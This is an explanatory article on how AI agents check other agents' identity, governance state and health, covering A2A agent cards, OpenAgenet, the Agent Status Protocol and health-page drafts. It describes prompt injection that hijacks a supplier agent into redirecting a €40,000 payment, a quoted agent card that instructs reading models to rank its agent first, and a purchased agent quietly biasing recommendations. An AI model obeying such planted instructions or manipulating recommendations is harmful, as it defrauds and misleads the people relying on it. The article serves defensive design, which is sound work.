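# How AI agents decide how far to trust other agents: checking governance, health and track record

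## The receiving agent's decision and what a signature tells it

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works on a task in a loop: it plans a step, acts through the tools its operator has given it, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent. Agents have begun to deal with agents run by other organisations. When one sends a request or a result, the receiving agent has to decide whether to act on it, often without a person watching. Cryptography can reliably identify who sent a message, but it doesn't establish whether the sender is still authorised, supervised, in working order and well behaved. Most methods for checking those things are recent and have not yet been put into practice.

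A purchasing agent that handles a manufacturer's invoices might receive a message from the agent of a longtime supplier. According to the message, the supplier has changed banks, and the open invoice of €40,000 should go to a new account. The message has a valid digital signature. In this example, the purchasing agent is the receiving agent, the supplier's agent is its peer, and the decision is whether to pay.

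### What the signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The supplier's agent holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and the supplier publishes the matching public key. To sign a message *m*, the agent computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*) and sends *m* and *s*. The receiving agent computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns true only if someone used that private key to sign exactly that text. If anyone changes one digit of the account number on the way, the check fails. The scheme depends on nobody being able to compute the private key from the public one.

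So the purchasing agent learns that a holder of the supplier's key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the request is safe to act on. The supplier may have suspended its agent an hour ago over a suspected break-in, or quarantined it (cut it off from other agents while staff investigate), without yet withdrawing the key. A vendor may have replaced the agent's language model overnight, and the new model may muddle account numbers. An attacker may have hidden instructions in a document the agent read (prompt injection), causing it to ask for the money to go to the attacker. Or the agent may have a bad record, with three wrong account notices to other customers since the spring. The signature is valid in all of these cases, and also if the supplier really has changed banks.

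The hijacked agent is the most awkward of these cases, because nobody has stolen a key or forged anything. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that current mechanisms authenticate the container of an identity (a token, a certificate, a signed document) but not its content, meaning the model, the operator's standing instructions to it, or the intent behind its next action. This claim rests on analysis, not measurement, but it hardly needs measuring, because an ordinary signature is computed from a key and a text, without using the model or its instructions. Remote attestation, in which a system produces signed evidence of what it is running, is an attempt to authenticate some of that content.

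The receiving agent may not even be able to tell exactly which agent is calling. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the password-like strings that programs use to log in to services. If five of the supplier's agents share one credential, the manufacturer can tell only that one of the five is calling.

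### Certificates and registries

A public key is only a number, so the purchasing agent needs a reason to connect it with the supplier. A certificate provides that reason. In it, an organisation called a certificate authority signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, usually a web domain. The receiving agent accepts the authority's own key without further proof, which makes that key a trust anchor. Web browsers rely on the same arrangement. The authority typically checks that the applicant controls the domain, but it does not examine the agent that runs there.

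A registry is a directory in which operators list their agents, with addresses and often keys. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a design that links domain names, certificates and entries in a public log, so that an agent can check that a peer's identity belongs to a domain, that its registration is current, and that it holds the right key. The project states the limit of these checks: "Applications still decide what a peer may do."

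An agent can also change while its name stays the same. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, describes a company that uses an AI procurement agent to compare suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, leaves its software and domain name unchanged, and nudges its recommendations towards the supplier's own products. Sine argues that the Agent Name Service would let businesses see whether an agent's ownership or software had changed. He is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard, and his claim goes further than the three checks above. A registry can show a sale only if someone reports it, and an owner who hopes customers won't notice has little reason to do so. A new version number would not show that the recommendations had become biased either.

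### A2A and the agent card

The two companies in the example built their agents separately, so the agents need a common format to exchange anything. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) provides one. Google published it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. In August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral host under the Linux Foundation. According to the foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support the protocol, and its production users include Huawei, whose phone assistant hands tasks to agents inside apps.

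*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the standard to four objects: a task, the messages about it, the artifact it produces, and the agent card, a file in which an operator describes an agent and how to reach it. The protocol's designers assumed that a client cannot see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. This is sensible, since companies will not expose the insides of their systems to every customer, but it means that the purchasing agent cannot check directly whether its peer's model has been replaced or its instructions hijacked.

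Nor do the protocol's rules on access fill the gap. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agent that receives a request must authenticate it against whatever requirements it has declared. What the authenticated sender may then do is "implementation-specific". The specification suggests some things to consider: the skill requested, the action attempted, rules on data access, and the scope of the sender's access token. The sender's present condition and past conduct are not among them, though an operator is free to add them. A shared protocol settles how two agents talk and leaves each operator to decide what to believe. (The purchasing example is in fact generous. A2A has a signature field for the card, while ordinary requests travel with a credential over an encrypted connection, so a supplier that signs each message is doing more than the standard asks.)

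The agent card has 14 fields, according to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026). Eight are compulsory, including a name, a free-text description, a version and a list of skills. Login methods and signatures are optional. No field shows whether the agent is suspended, whether it is currently working or how it has performed in the past. Everything on the card is the operator's own account of its agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls agent cards "fundamentally self-claims" and raises the question of who vouches for their accuracy.

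Signing a card still helps protect clients from substituted cards. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains that anyone who could substitute a card could send a client's calls to another host or remove a login requirement. To prevent this, the publisher's software rewrites the card in a canonical form, with fixed ordering and spacing, and signs the result. The client rewrites the card the same way, so that both sides work on identical bytes, and checks the signature. Both signing and checking are opt-in in AG2.

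The protocol's own host has been inconsistent about how much this proves. The Agentic AI Foundation's announcement describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Two weeks later, on the same site, Ghumare (2026) wrote in *A2A v1.0*, the second part of the guide, that signing "fixes card integrity" but not identity, and that the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. Ghumare is right, because the signature in the guide's sample code includes the web address from which to fetch the public key. An impostor can therefore sign a card with their own key and put their own address there. The check then succeeds unless the client insists on a key that it has an independent reason to accept.

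A genuine card can mislead too. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for cards at 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid ones. Two people read them all and, after settling ten disagreements, classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card included a statement that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests, which is an instruction to any language model that reads it. The researchers also tried nine models as automatic screeners. GPT-5.5 agreed best with the human readers, catching 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagging 14 benign ones. That is useful for screening, but the human readers judged only what the cards contain, and nobody checked whether the agents behind the 282 benign cards behave as described.

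The count of 310 also suggests that connecting agents to one another is still new. It leaves out agents inside company networks and cards that partners exchange privately, so it is not a full count of A2A agents. But it fits what a selection of companies told Reid and colleagues in mid-2026: organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design, and the agents they expose to outsiders mostly do narrow jobs under strict limits.

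### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is how far the receiving agent will act on what a peer sends, given the request and the stakes. Trustworthiness is how reliably the peer does what it should. The two can differ, because the purchasing agent can trust a hijacked peer or turn away a sound one. Its operator controls how far it trusts a peer but not how trustworthy that peer is, which has to be judged from evidence, most of it indirect.

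*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a related distinction between reputation, the public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust, a private threshold that the delegating party sets according to context. An agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task. A signature alone might therefore be enough for the supplier's agent to change a delivery date but not a bank account, even though the agent is the same in both cases. On this view, reputation is evidence of trustworthiness and can be wrong.

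How much evidence a receiving agent needs also depends on the governance it shares with its peer. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, and trust rests on provenance. If the request to change accounts came from the manufacturer's own finance agent, for example, staff could find out who built that agent, read its logs and switch it off. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, either by agreement among themselves or by joining a platform that sets them. Trust is then mediated. On a platform, the purchasing agent relies on the platform's operator to admit suitable members and deal with those who break the rules. Open environments have no such authority, and the default is distrust. Trust between the parties is "verified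 or absent", so the receiving agent contains and checks every interaction.

The purchasing example may not belong in the federated tier, even though the manufacturer and the supplier know each other and have a contract. Suppose the contract covers prices and delivery but not what the agents may do, who can suspend them or how the other side would hear of a suspension. The companies then share some governance but their agents share practically none, so by the test of minimum common governance the exchange looks much more like the open tier. Years of good business between two firms do not by themselves give one firm's software grounds to rely on the other's.

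### Six questions about a peer

Before acting on the request to pay a new account, the purchasing agent has to check four things about the peer. The first is its identity, which signatures, certificates and registries help to establish. The second is its governance state, which is whether it is authorised now, under a named policy and overseer and with no suspension in force. The third is its health state, which is whether it is now running and responding as it should. A fully authorised agent can be in poor health. The fourth is its track record, which is how it has behaved so far.

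For every answer, the receiving agent also needs to know who gave it and how recently. The source may be the peer itself, a platform, a piece of hardware or another agent. A peer's own week-old statement that it is authorised is worth much less than confirmation from the supplier's control system ten seconds ago.

A good result on one check does not make up for a bad result on another. An agent with a spotless record may be under suspension, and an agent that is authorised and responsive may be acting on an attacker's instructions. If a supplier's agent asks to change bank details, a careful buyer would have a person phone the supplier on a number already on file, whatever the agent's credentials. But a company that phoned about every message would get little benefit from a purchasing agent, so it has to decide what evidence is enough for each kind of request.

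### The standing of the proposals

Many of the proposals for answering these questions are Internet-Drafts, working documents posted at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts*, anyone can write one, drafts have no formal status, and the opinions in them are the authors' alone. A draft gains standing if a working group adopts it or if it is approved as an RFC, the form in which the IETF publishes its finished documents. Otherwise it is valid for six months at most, and the standard notice allows people to cite it only as "work in progress" (IETF, 2024).

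The file name usually shows whether a draft is a working-group document or an individual submission. Working-group names begin with "draft-ietf", while individual submissions typically carry an author's surname, according to the IETF's *Handling and Adoption of I-Ds by WGs* (2020). *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (2025) lists among its sources "draft-narajala-ans", on the Agent Name Service, and "draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth", on authorisation for agents. Both names follow the pattern for individual submissions.

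One of the individual drafts that Otsuka and colleagues examined, on authentication for agents, combines existing standards that the company Block already runs in production. It specifies in some detail how an agent should prove that it holds a key and how to tie the agent to a human or organisational owner. When they reviewed the draft in April 2026, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

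## Governance state: whether a peer is authorised and supervised now

A peer's governance state is whether it is currently authorised under a named policy and overseer, and free of suspension or quarantine. This depends on decisions by people and control systems, so it can change even if the agent itself has not changed.

The definition has four parts, which a receiving agent can check separately. Authorisation is the supplier's permission for its agent to do certain things, and the scope is the list of those things, which might include changing delivery dates but not bank details. The policy is the set of rules the agent works under, which might require a second employee to approve any change of account. The overseer is the person or body that is responsible for the agent and can stop it. A restriction is a limit placed on the agent since it was authorised, such as a suspension.

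*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, lists similar evidence under the name Know Your Agent: a mandate, transaction limits, approved counterparties, a policy version, a way to revoke authority, a human owner and a pause control. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that authorisation should apply to a particular version of an agent. In its design, the operator registers each agent's purpose, risk class, owner and tools, along with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the agent's definition. The operator must register the agent again after any change to its prompts or tools. When a task starts, the control software compares the running agent's hash with the registered one. This check detects changes only to what the operator included in the hash.

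A peer's identity doesn't show whether it is currently authorised and supervised. Even a peer that is both may still act improperly. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to issue refunds up to a set amount. A refund below that amount passes the access check, even if that particular refund needed a manager's approval or the customer's consent.

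### OpenAgenet's ordered check

*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes an open-source system of the same name for registering and finding agents. Registrars take in registrations, a central Root platform verifies and publishes them, and Discovery nodes answer searches. A governance body authorises, suspends and revokes registrars and Discovery nodes through entries on a blockchain. A program called an indexer reads those entries and keeps a list of each node's current status.

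When a registrar submits an agent for publication, the Root platform works through five steps:

1. It identifies the registrar and verifies the signature on the request.
2. It looks up the registrar's current governance state and how recently the indexer synchronised with the blockchain.
3. It checks that the requested action falls within the registrar's authorised domains and capabilities.
4. It verifies the submitted agent's record: who controls it, its version, its hash and its content.
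5. It logs the reason for accepting, rejecting or delaying the request.

A node's status can be active, suspended, revoked or unknown, and the platform processes new submissions as normal only from active registrars. If the governance body suspended a registrar this morning, a flawless record that the registrar submits now with a valid signature would pass the first step but fail the second. Each governance event carries a sequence number and a hash of the previous event, so the indexer can detect a missing or altered entry. If it finds one, the platform treats the node's status as unknown and blocks high-risk actions.

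Under Xu's rule, success at a later step cannot make up for insufficient evidence at an earlier one. A valid signature on the agent's record may show who controls the agent, but it does not show that the registrar submitting the record is still authorised. The platform accepts only if the signature, state, scope and resource checks all pass. If it instead used a score in which each check counted for a quarter, a revoked registrar that passed the other three checks would score 0.75 and might be accepted.

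Every check must pass, so their order doesn't change the answer, but it matters in practice. The platform has to know which registrar is calling before it can look up the registrar's state, and it needs the state record to learn the scope. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a stricter approach to logging, in which the gate logs an approved action before passing it on and refuses the action if the write fails, so that no action goes ahead unrecorded.

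There is some evidence that the checks work as written. In tests first reported in Xu's *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), copies of the services each ran without one check (scope, registration credentials or freshness). The complete version accepted no invalid cases, while each weakened version accepted the cases designed for its missing check. Xu describes this as evidence about individual mechanisms, not a general proof of security. The public event log is less informative because the five suspensions it records, all on 4 June 2026 and all lifted within 30 seconds, look like drills. How the process would handle a registrar that has really misbehaved is still unknown.

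### When an ordinary peer runs the check

The five steps are written for a registry platform, and the governance state in step two is the registrar's, not the registered agent's. A registrar in good standing can register an agent whose owner later stops supervising it.

Xu lists more checks for a caller that wants to use a registered agent. The caller confirms who controls the agent, verifies its registration credential and the Root platform's proof of publication, and checks the governance status, the version and the address. It then applies its own policy and can allow the call, reject it, keep the result for display only or send it to a person. If the governance data are stale or unavailable, it should reject sensitive calls or send them for review. A listing in the registry makes an agent a candidate but does not authorise anyone to call it.

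The purchasing agent in the bank-account example would have a harder time, because the manufacturer sees only what the supplier chooses to show, whereas the Root platform has its own feed of governance events. OpenAgenet's domains are also too broad to establish whether the supplier's agent may announce a new bank account, since they are subject areas such as software engineering. That authorisation has to come from the supplier or the contract. At step four, the purchasing agent would have to verify the claim that the supplier has changed banks, but a hash can show only that the text is intact, not that the claim is true.

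The rule that other evidence cannot make up for missing evidence also applies here. For example, a correct invoice number and a familiar writing style do not replace confirmation that the agent is allowed to change payment details.

### The Agent Status Protocol

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each working agent send short status messages to a server run by the agent's operator. Dashboards and other programs subscribe to the updates. The messages describe the agent along five independent dimensions, including governance, so an agent can be working perfectly and still be in quarantine. Version 0.1 is a proposal for discussion, and no standards body has reviewed it.

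The protocol defines five governance states but mostly leaves the response to whoever reads them, so the right-hand column below gives a cautious response to each for the purchasing agent.

| State | Meaning | Response to the payment request |
|---|---|---|
| normal | No governance restriction | Go on to the other checks |
| sandboxed | Running with reduced permissions | Refuse unless the supplier confirms that the agent may still announce account changes |
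| quarantined | Isolated after odd behaviour, such as a suspected prompt injection | Refuse, and have a person look at the agent's other recent messages |
| policy-violation | Attempted something its policy forbids | Refuse until the supplier explains what happened |
| under-review | Suspended until an operator has reviewed it | Hold the request until the review ends |

Three parties can set these states: the agent itself, a guardrail (a program that screens agents for dangerous output) or an operator. Operators rank above guardrails, and guardrails rank above agents. Only a party that ranks at least as high as the one that set a state can clear it, so a guardrail cannot lift a quarantine imposed by an operator.

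Gosmar and colleagues describe how an alert might lead to a quarantine. A monitoring agent suspects that someone has injected instructions into a summarising agent and marks that agent as under-review. A coordinating agent compares the change with other alerts and with the summarising agent's health, then either restores that agent to normal or quarantines it. If it is quarantined, other programs stop sending it work, and the operator may cancel the credential it uses to report its status. The coordinator acts with an operator's rank because the protocol's definition of an operator includes programs acting on a person's behalf, so a review by an operator doesn't always involve a person.

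The source of a state matters as much as the state. A report of "normal" from an operator who has just finished a review is much better evidence than the same report from the agent it describes. A missing entry should not count as normal, because the governance dimension is optional.

The purchasing agent could not easily use any of this today. A status server covers one deployment, and the protocol has no method yet for combining servers or telling outsiders where an agent is registered. Observers also need permission to read the server, because an attacker could benefit from knowing which systems exist and when they fail. The supplier would therefore have to let the manufacturer see at least part of its server. Even then, the manufacturer would learn mainly about restrictions, because the protocol has no standard fields for the agent's policy, scope of authority or owner.

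### Hard cases

**A fully authorised agent under a bad policy.** Suppose the supplier's policy lets its agent announce a new bank account without anyone's approval. The agent has permission, a named owner and no restrictions, so its governance state is good. Acting on the announcement is still dangerous, so the manufacturer needs its own policy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates the evidence about a system from the policy that turns that evidence into permission. Given the same evidence about a little-tested trading model, one organisation might forbid it to place orders, while another might allow simulated trades with value limits and human confirmation. The manufacturer can likewise require a phone call for every new account, however the supplier governs its agent.

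**A well-behaved agent whose authorisation lapsed an hour ago.** Its conduct is spotless and its governance state is bad. The receiving agent should refuse new commitments, because the supplier may not stand behind them. Reid and colleagues give an example in which nobody acts in bad faith. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000 and then, during several days of negotiation, corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new one, and the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) would prevent this by checking every action against the agent's authority at the time of the request. A lapse need not cast doubt on earlier work, though. Under Xu's rules, even a revoked node's past records can stand if other evidence confirms them. (How quickly news of a revocation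 travels is a question of freshness.)

**Two organisations may mean different things by "compliant".** The supplier might use the word for an agent that passed last year's security review, while the manufacturer might use it for one that has a person approve its payment changes. A shared message format does not help, because both sides can fill in the same field correctly and mean different things. Reid and colleagues give "authorised" as an example of such a field and note that an attacker could exploit the difference. They propose an agreement that defines the key terms. Without one, the purchasing agent should disregard the label and ask which policy applies, which version, and whether it requires a person to approve a new account. OpenAgenet's records include a hash of the governing policy, which can show that two parties have the same document but not that they interpret it the same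 way.

Under the Agent Status Protocol, a quarantined agent cannot set its own status to normal, because it ranks below whoever quarantined it. But only the status server enforces this rule. The agent can still tell the purchasing agent that its status is normal, so the purchasing agent has to get the status from the server. For deployments with no central server, Gosmar and colleagues recommend signing each status message so that readers can verify who set the state. A stolen operator credential would defeat both arrangements, and version 0.1 leaves each deployment to decide how to issue and revoke credentials.

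### Whether governed peers deserve more trust

Most of these proposals rest on the idea that a governed peer deserves more trust than an ungoverned one. The argument needs four premises:

1. A governed peer works under limits that someone has set.
2. Those limits hold, or the overseer steps in when they fail.
3. The receiving agent can reliably find out that this is so.
4. The limits protect the receiving agent's side as well as the peer's own.

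If all four are true, a governed peer is less likely to cause harm than a similar peer without governance.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but the limits may not restrict anything. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, one example check confirms only that an agent's record has a purpose, a risk class and an owner. An operator could pass it by writing "general assistance" in the purpose field. A receiving agent could address this by giving credit only for policies whose content it knows. That works between regular partners, who can read each other's policies once and then watch for new versions, but it is much harder with strangers.

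Whether limits hold depends a lot on what they restrict. Reid and colleagues point out that human overseers often cannot keep up because agents can act faster than anyone can review them. But some limits need no human judgement. In *MAGIQ* (2026), by Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, an agent's owner sets which agents it may contact, how many sessions it may open, how many messages it may send and how long it may work. The system enforces the message limit with a hash chain, a series of values in which each is the hash of the one before. The owner signs the last value, and the agent sends one earlier value with each message, working backwards. Nobody can compute an earlier value from a later one, so the receiver can count the messages, and the agent runs out of values when it reaches its limit.

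Avizheh and colleagues prove that the system enforces these limits even when agents are corrupted and behave arbitrarily. This answers the objection, but only for what the system can count. A hijacked supplier agent can ask for €40,000 in one message, and that message could be well within its budget.

A deeper problem with the third premise is that the evidence usually comes from the governance system itself. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that a decision engine cannot certify its own decisions, because its trustworthiness is what is in question. The paper also describes an agent that depends on software an attacker replaced yesterday. The governance system correctly identifies the agent, authorises it and records what it does, but the agent is still compromised. Xu concedes that if someone captures OpenAgenet's governance process, cryptography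 cannot distinguish their decisions from legitimate ones. *MAGIQ*'s proofs assume that the users who own the agents are trustworthy, but a manufacturer dealing with an unknown supplier doesn't know whether that is true.

Capturing a governance body is probably harder than hijacking one agent, but a successful capture would affect every agent under that body. A peer's governance state is therefore most reliable as a guide to trust when the receiving agent has some evidence that the peer's operator does not control, such as attestation that a stated policy is really running.

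The fourth premise is the weakest, because operators govern agents mainly for their own protection. Avizheh and colleagues, for instance, start from the concern that agents may act against their users' interests. The procurement agent in Sine's example, bought by one of the suppliers it was meant to compare, could be very well governed and still steer customers towards its owner's products, and its overseer would see nothing to correct. Shared rules are the best reply to this objection. Reid and colleagues suggest that, under a common agreement, the parties can set standards of conduct and procedures for disputes, and a platform can keep records of past behaviour. A governed agent is then bound by terms that the other side has also accepted. Without such an agreement, the manufacturer has little reason to think that the supplier's rules were written with the manufacturer's interests in mind.

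One can also defend the conclusion by appealing to accountability. If a system ties every message to an agent and its owner, as *MAGIQ* does, the manufacturer knows whom to pursue when something goes wrong. This is a good reason to do business with a governed peer and may deter some owners from cheating, but it is only a weak reason to believe a particular message. Recovering a payment depends on cooperation, contracts or courts, which all work far more slowly than the agents.

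No test of these systems shows whether governed agents behave better than ungoverned ones. Xu's tests measured whether OpenAgenet rejects invalid cases, and the *MAGIQ* evaluation measured computing and communication overhead. Comparing governed and ungoverned agents would be difficult because companies that govern their agents carefully probably build them carefully too.

For now, a bad governance state is a much stronger reason to refuse than a good one is to accept. If the supplier has quarantined its own agent, the manufacturer should wait even if it can't rely on any of the four premises, and a false alarm only causes a delay. It would need all four to justify paying €40,000 because the agent's status is normal.

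## Health state: whether a peer is working properly now

A peer's health state is whether it is running and responding as it should now. It can be poor even when the peer's governance state is perfect. The supplier's agent might have full authority to announce a new bank account while its database connection is down and half its requests end in errors.

"Responding as it should" can refer to an agent's operational health, meaning that it is up, quick and free of errors, or to its behavioural integrity, meaning that it behaves as it did when others came to rely on it. Good operational health doesn't establish behavioural integrity, because a hijacked agent can still respond quickly and without errors.

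### A public health page

*Agent Health State* (Liang, 2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes that every agent publish a small file about its own condition at a fixed path on its server, /.well-known/agent-health. Anyone may fetch the basic file without logging in. Liang posted the draft as an individual submission on 7 June 2026, and it expires on 7 December unless a new version replaces it.

Besides an identifier and a timestamp, the file has three groups of fields:

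- **Health:** the agent's status, the last time it was healthy, and the seconds since its last restart. A recent restart together with a poor status may mean that the program keeps crashing.
- **Calibration:** the share of requests that got a valid response (the response ratio), the share that failed, the median and 99th-percentile response times, the length of the measurement window, and the number of requests sampled.
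- **Decay:** whether the response ratio is stable, declining or improving, the days since the operator last changed the underlying model, and the date of the last update to the agent's declared capabilities.

Liang uses "calibration" to mean a success rate, but in discussions of trust the word usually means how well an agent's trust in a peer matches that peer's reliability.

The status takes one of four values, and the draft recommends a response to each.

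| Status | Condition | Advice to the caller |
|---|---|---|
| healthy | Response ratio of at least 0.95 | Go ahead |
| degraded | Ratio of at least 0.50 but below 0.95, or 99th-percentile response time above three times the declared baseline | Go ahead with caution, for example with shorter timeouts, simpler requests or a backup agent |
| unhealthy | Ratio below 0.50 | Avoid the agent; retry after five minutes or use another |
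| unknown | Fewer than 10 requests in the window, or no monitoring | Go ahead as usual and watch for errors |

The file has no field for the declared baseline, so a caller can't check that part of the "degraded" condition. "Unknown" would be the usual answer for some time, because it is the default for agents without monitoring and operators have been slow to publish comparable files. Cloudflare found two kinds of these files, which describe a site's tools and interfaces for software to read, on fewer than 15 sites in an entire dataset.

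The decision flow can give a better recommendation to an agent that is completely down than to one that fails 60% of its requests. Liang recommends serving the health page from the same place as the agent, so when the agent goes down, the page often will too. A caller that gets no reply should treat the status as unknown, since the network may be at fault, and the advice for unknown is to go ahead. Going ahead does little harm if the caller only wants a delivery date, but the caller may need to be stricter about a missing status when money is at stake.

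### How long an outage takes to show

The draft recommends a measurement window of 24 hours. Suppose that requests arrive at a steady rate, that all of them succeeded over the past day, and that the agent then fails completely. After *t* hours, failed requests fill *t* of the 24 hours in the window:

response ratio = (24 − *t*) / 24 = 1 − *t*/24

The ratio drops below 0.95 once *t* passes 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 hours, or 72 minutes, and below 0.50 after 12 hours. An agent that has answered nobody for an hour is therefore still "healthy", and one that stopped working several hours ago is only "degraded".

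Recovery takes even longer to show. If the outage lasts two hours, the ratio falls to 22/24, or about 0.92, and stays there until the failures begin to leave the window, 24 hours after the outage began. The agent is rated "healthy" again 22 hours and 48 minutes after it was repaired.

The trend field doesn't give an earlier warning of a sudden failure. It changes only when the ratio differs from the previous window's by more than 0.10. In this example, that takes 2.4 hours, twice as long as the change to "degraded".

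An operator can shorten the window to as little as five minutes. A total outage then shows after 15 seconds and makes the agent "unhealthy" after two and a half minutes. But the agent needs ten requests in those five minutes to have a status, so a supplier's agent that receives 30 customer requests a day would nearly always be "unknown".

All of this assumes that something counts the failed requests. If the agent's own program counts them, it may record nothing while it is down and come back with a perfect ratio. The draft doesn't specify who should count them.

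### Valid responses that are wrong

Under the draft, a request fails if it ends in an error code, a timeout or a malformed reply, and succeeds otherwise. If the supplier's agent sends a wrong account number in a correctly formatted message, its response ratio goes up. The ratio therefore misses agents that are running but hallucinating, which is one of Liang's objections to simple "ping" checks.

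Agents that answer may often answer incorrectly. AgentStatus' *Agent Reliability Report* (2026), which covers about 4.5 million tests of 6,259 agents in March 2026, found that 56.6% of the agents were online and 89% gave wrong answers. AgentStatus is an agent-monitoring business, and the second figure depends heavily on the questions and on what counted as wrong. But even if the error rate were much lower, the response ratio would be a poor guide to correctness.

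An average can also hide a failure in the one task that matters. The supplier's agent could fail every request about bank details and still be rated "healthy" if those requests made up no more than 5% of its traffic. In long tasks, the error may come well before anyone notices it. Another Internet-Draft, *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026), points out that conventional metrics can identify a failed request but often can't show whether a failure is emerging or which earlier event caused it.

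Outsiders can also push the ratio down, because the draft counts as failures all the error codes that servers use to reject faulty or unauthorised requests. If an agent handles 1,000 good requests a day and correctly rejects 53 junk requests from an attacker, its ratio falls to 1,000/1,053, just under 0.95. With 1,001 junk requests, the agent becomes "unhealthy" and callers should avoid it. Counting only failures on the agent's own side would fix most of this problem.

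### The survey of public agents

Liang's main evidence that agents need a health page is a survey of 181,666 agents with public web addresses, monitored for the 30 days up to 7 June 2026. Only 2,201 (1.2%) returned a valid response. The rate was 0% for 49 custom chatbots (GPTs) from OpenAI's marketplace, 100% for the eight agents on a platform called Meyo, and between 0.5% and 15% on other platforms.

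The survey leaves out company agents behind firewalls and agents that require an API key or run on private networks. Liang also concedes that some failures may come from dead links to listings that marketplaces had removed. The draft doesn't report what request the monitor sent, how often it tried or what responses it accepted as valid, so it is hard to tell a broken agent from one that rejects unknown callers. Login walls are a common obstacle to outside testing and one of the main reasons Hlido (2026), which publishes reviews of agents, reached high confidence in only 21% of its reviews.

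The survey also uses "agent" very broadly. It takes its categories from AgentRisk, an index of public agents. *How We Index 2M+ AI Agents Across Platforms* (Agent-Risk, 2026) lists about 2 million web apps on Hugging Face as the index's largest source, along with about 700,000 GPTs. Many such apps are abandoned demonstrations. GPTs run inside ChatGPT, so 49 failures out of 49 probably reflect how the monitor tried to reach them more than whether they work.

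A listing on AgentRisk is weak evidence that an agent is working. Two days after the survey period ended, AgentRisk reported that 99.96% of its entries had "real, verifiable data". That check looks for empty descriptions, default profiles and missing activity dates, so an entry can pass even if its agent isn't running. In May, AgentRisk had found 29,664 entries with "Try It" buttons that led to unreachable addresses.

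The survey is therefore decent evidence that a public listing is a poor guide to whether an agent can be reached. It doesn't show that 98.8% of the agents businesses use are broken. It also gives little support for health pages, because a caller that contacts a dead address finds out at once, and a health page on the same server would be unreachable too. Health pages would be more useful for agents that still respond but have started to fail, which the survey didn't count separately.

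### What a health page gives away

A page that anyone can read is also useful to attackers. Someone flooding the supplier's agent with requests could tell from its response times whether the flood was working. An attacker could also see from a model change zero days ago that the operator has had little time to test the system. Competitors could estimate the supplier's daily traffic, since the number of requests sampled over a 24-hour window may be close to it.

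Liang forbids operators from publishing server versions, internal network addresses or error traces, and describes the metrics as intentionally coarse. For a personal assistant, the draft recommends showing only "healthy" or "unhealthy", or putting the details behind a login, because daily uptime patterns could reveal when its owner is active. The Agent Status Protocol protects operators better by requiring readers to have permission, but this excludes the strangers for whom Liang designed the page.

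The draft also warns that a compromised agent could report itself healthy while acting maliciously, though attestation is meant to make such false reports harder. Callers "MUST NOT treat a 'healthy' status as proof of trustworthiness" and should combine it with checks on identity and behaviour.

### Whether an agent is acting like itself

Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, proposes a way to detect whether an agent is "currently acting like itself". The protocol is meant to catch changes that credentials don't reveal, such as a hijack or a replaced model. The draft expired on 6 October 2026.

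An agent submits a sample of its text to a scanner, a measuring service that must be independent of the agent's operator. The scanner scores the text from 0 (no deviation) to 1 on coherence drift, hallucination density and alignment friction, then signs the result. The agent adds its own signature and broadcasts the result with both signatures. Each peer checks the signatures and updates its own 0-to-1 trust score for the agent.

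The update uses *M*, the worst of the three measurements. At the default settings, if *M* is 0.3 or more, the peer multiplies the trust score by 1 − 0.4*M*. If *M* is lower, the peer adds at most 0.05 to the score. An agent that has completed a probation period counts as trusted at 0.7 or above, suspect from 0.4 to 0.7, and quarantined below 0.4. Each peer calculates for itself whether an agent is quarantined, without needing a decision by the agent's operator.

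Scores also decay by 0.1% a second, so they halve in under 12 minutes without new scans. An agent at 0.7 loses trust at a rate of about 2.5 points an hour (0.7 × 0.001 × 3,600). A clean scan restores at most 0.05, so the agent needs about 50 clean scans an hour to stay trusted. It must also send a signed heartbeat at least every two minutes, and five minutes of silence makes it suspect at once.

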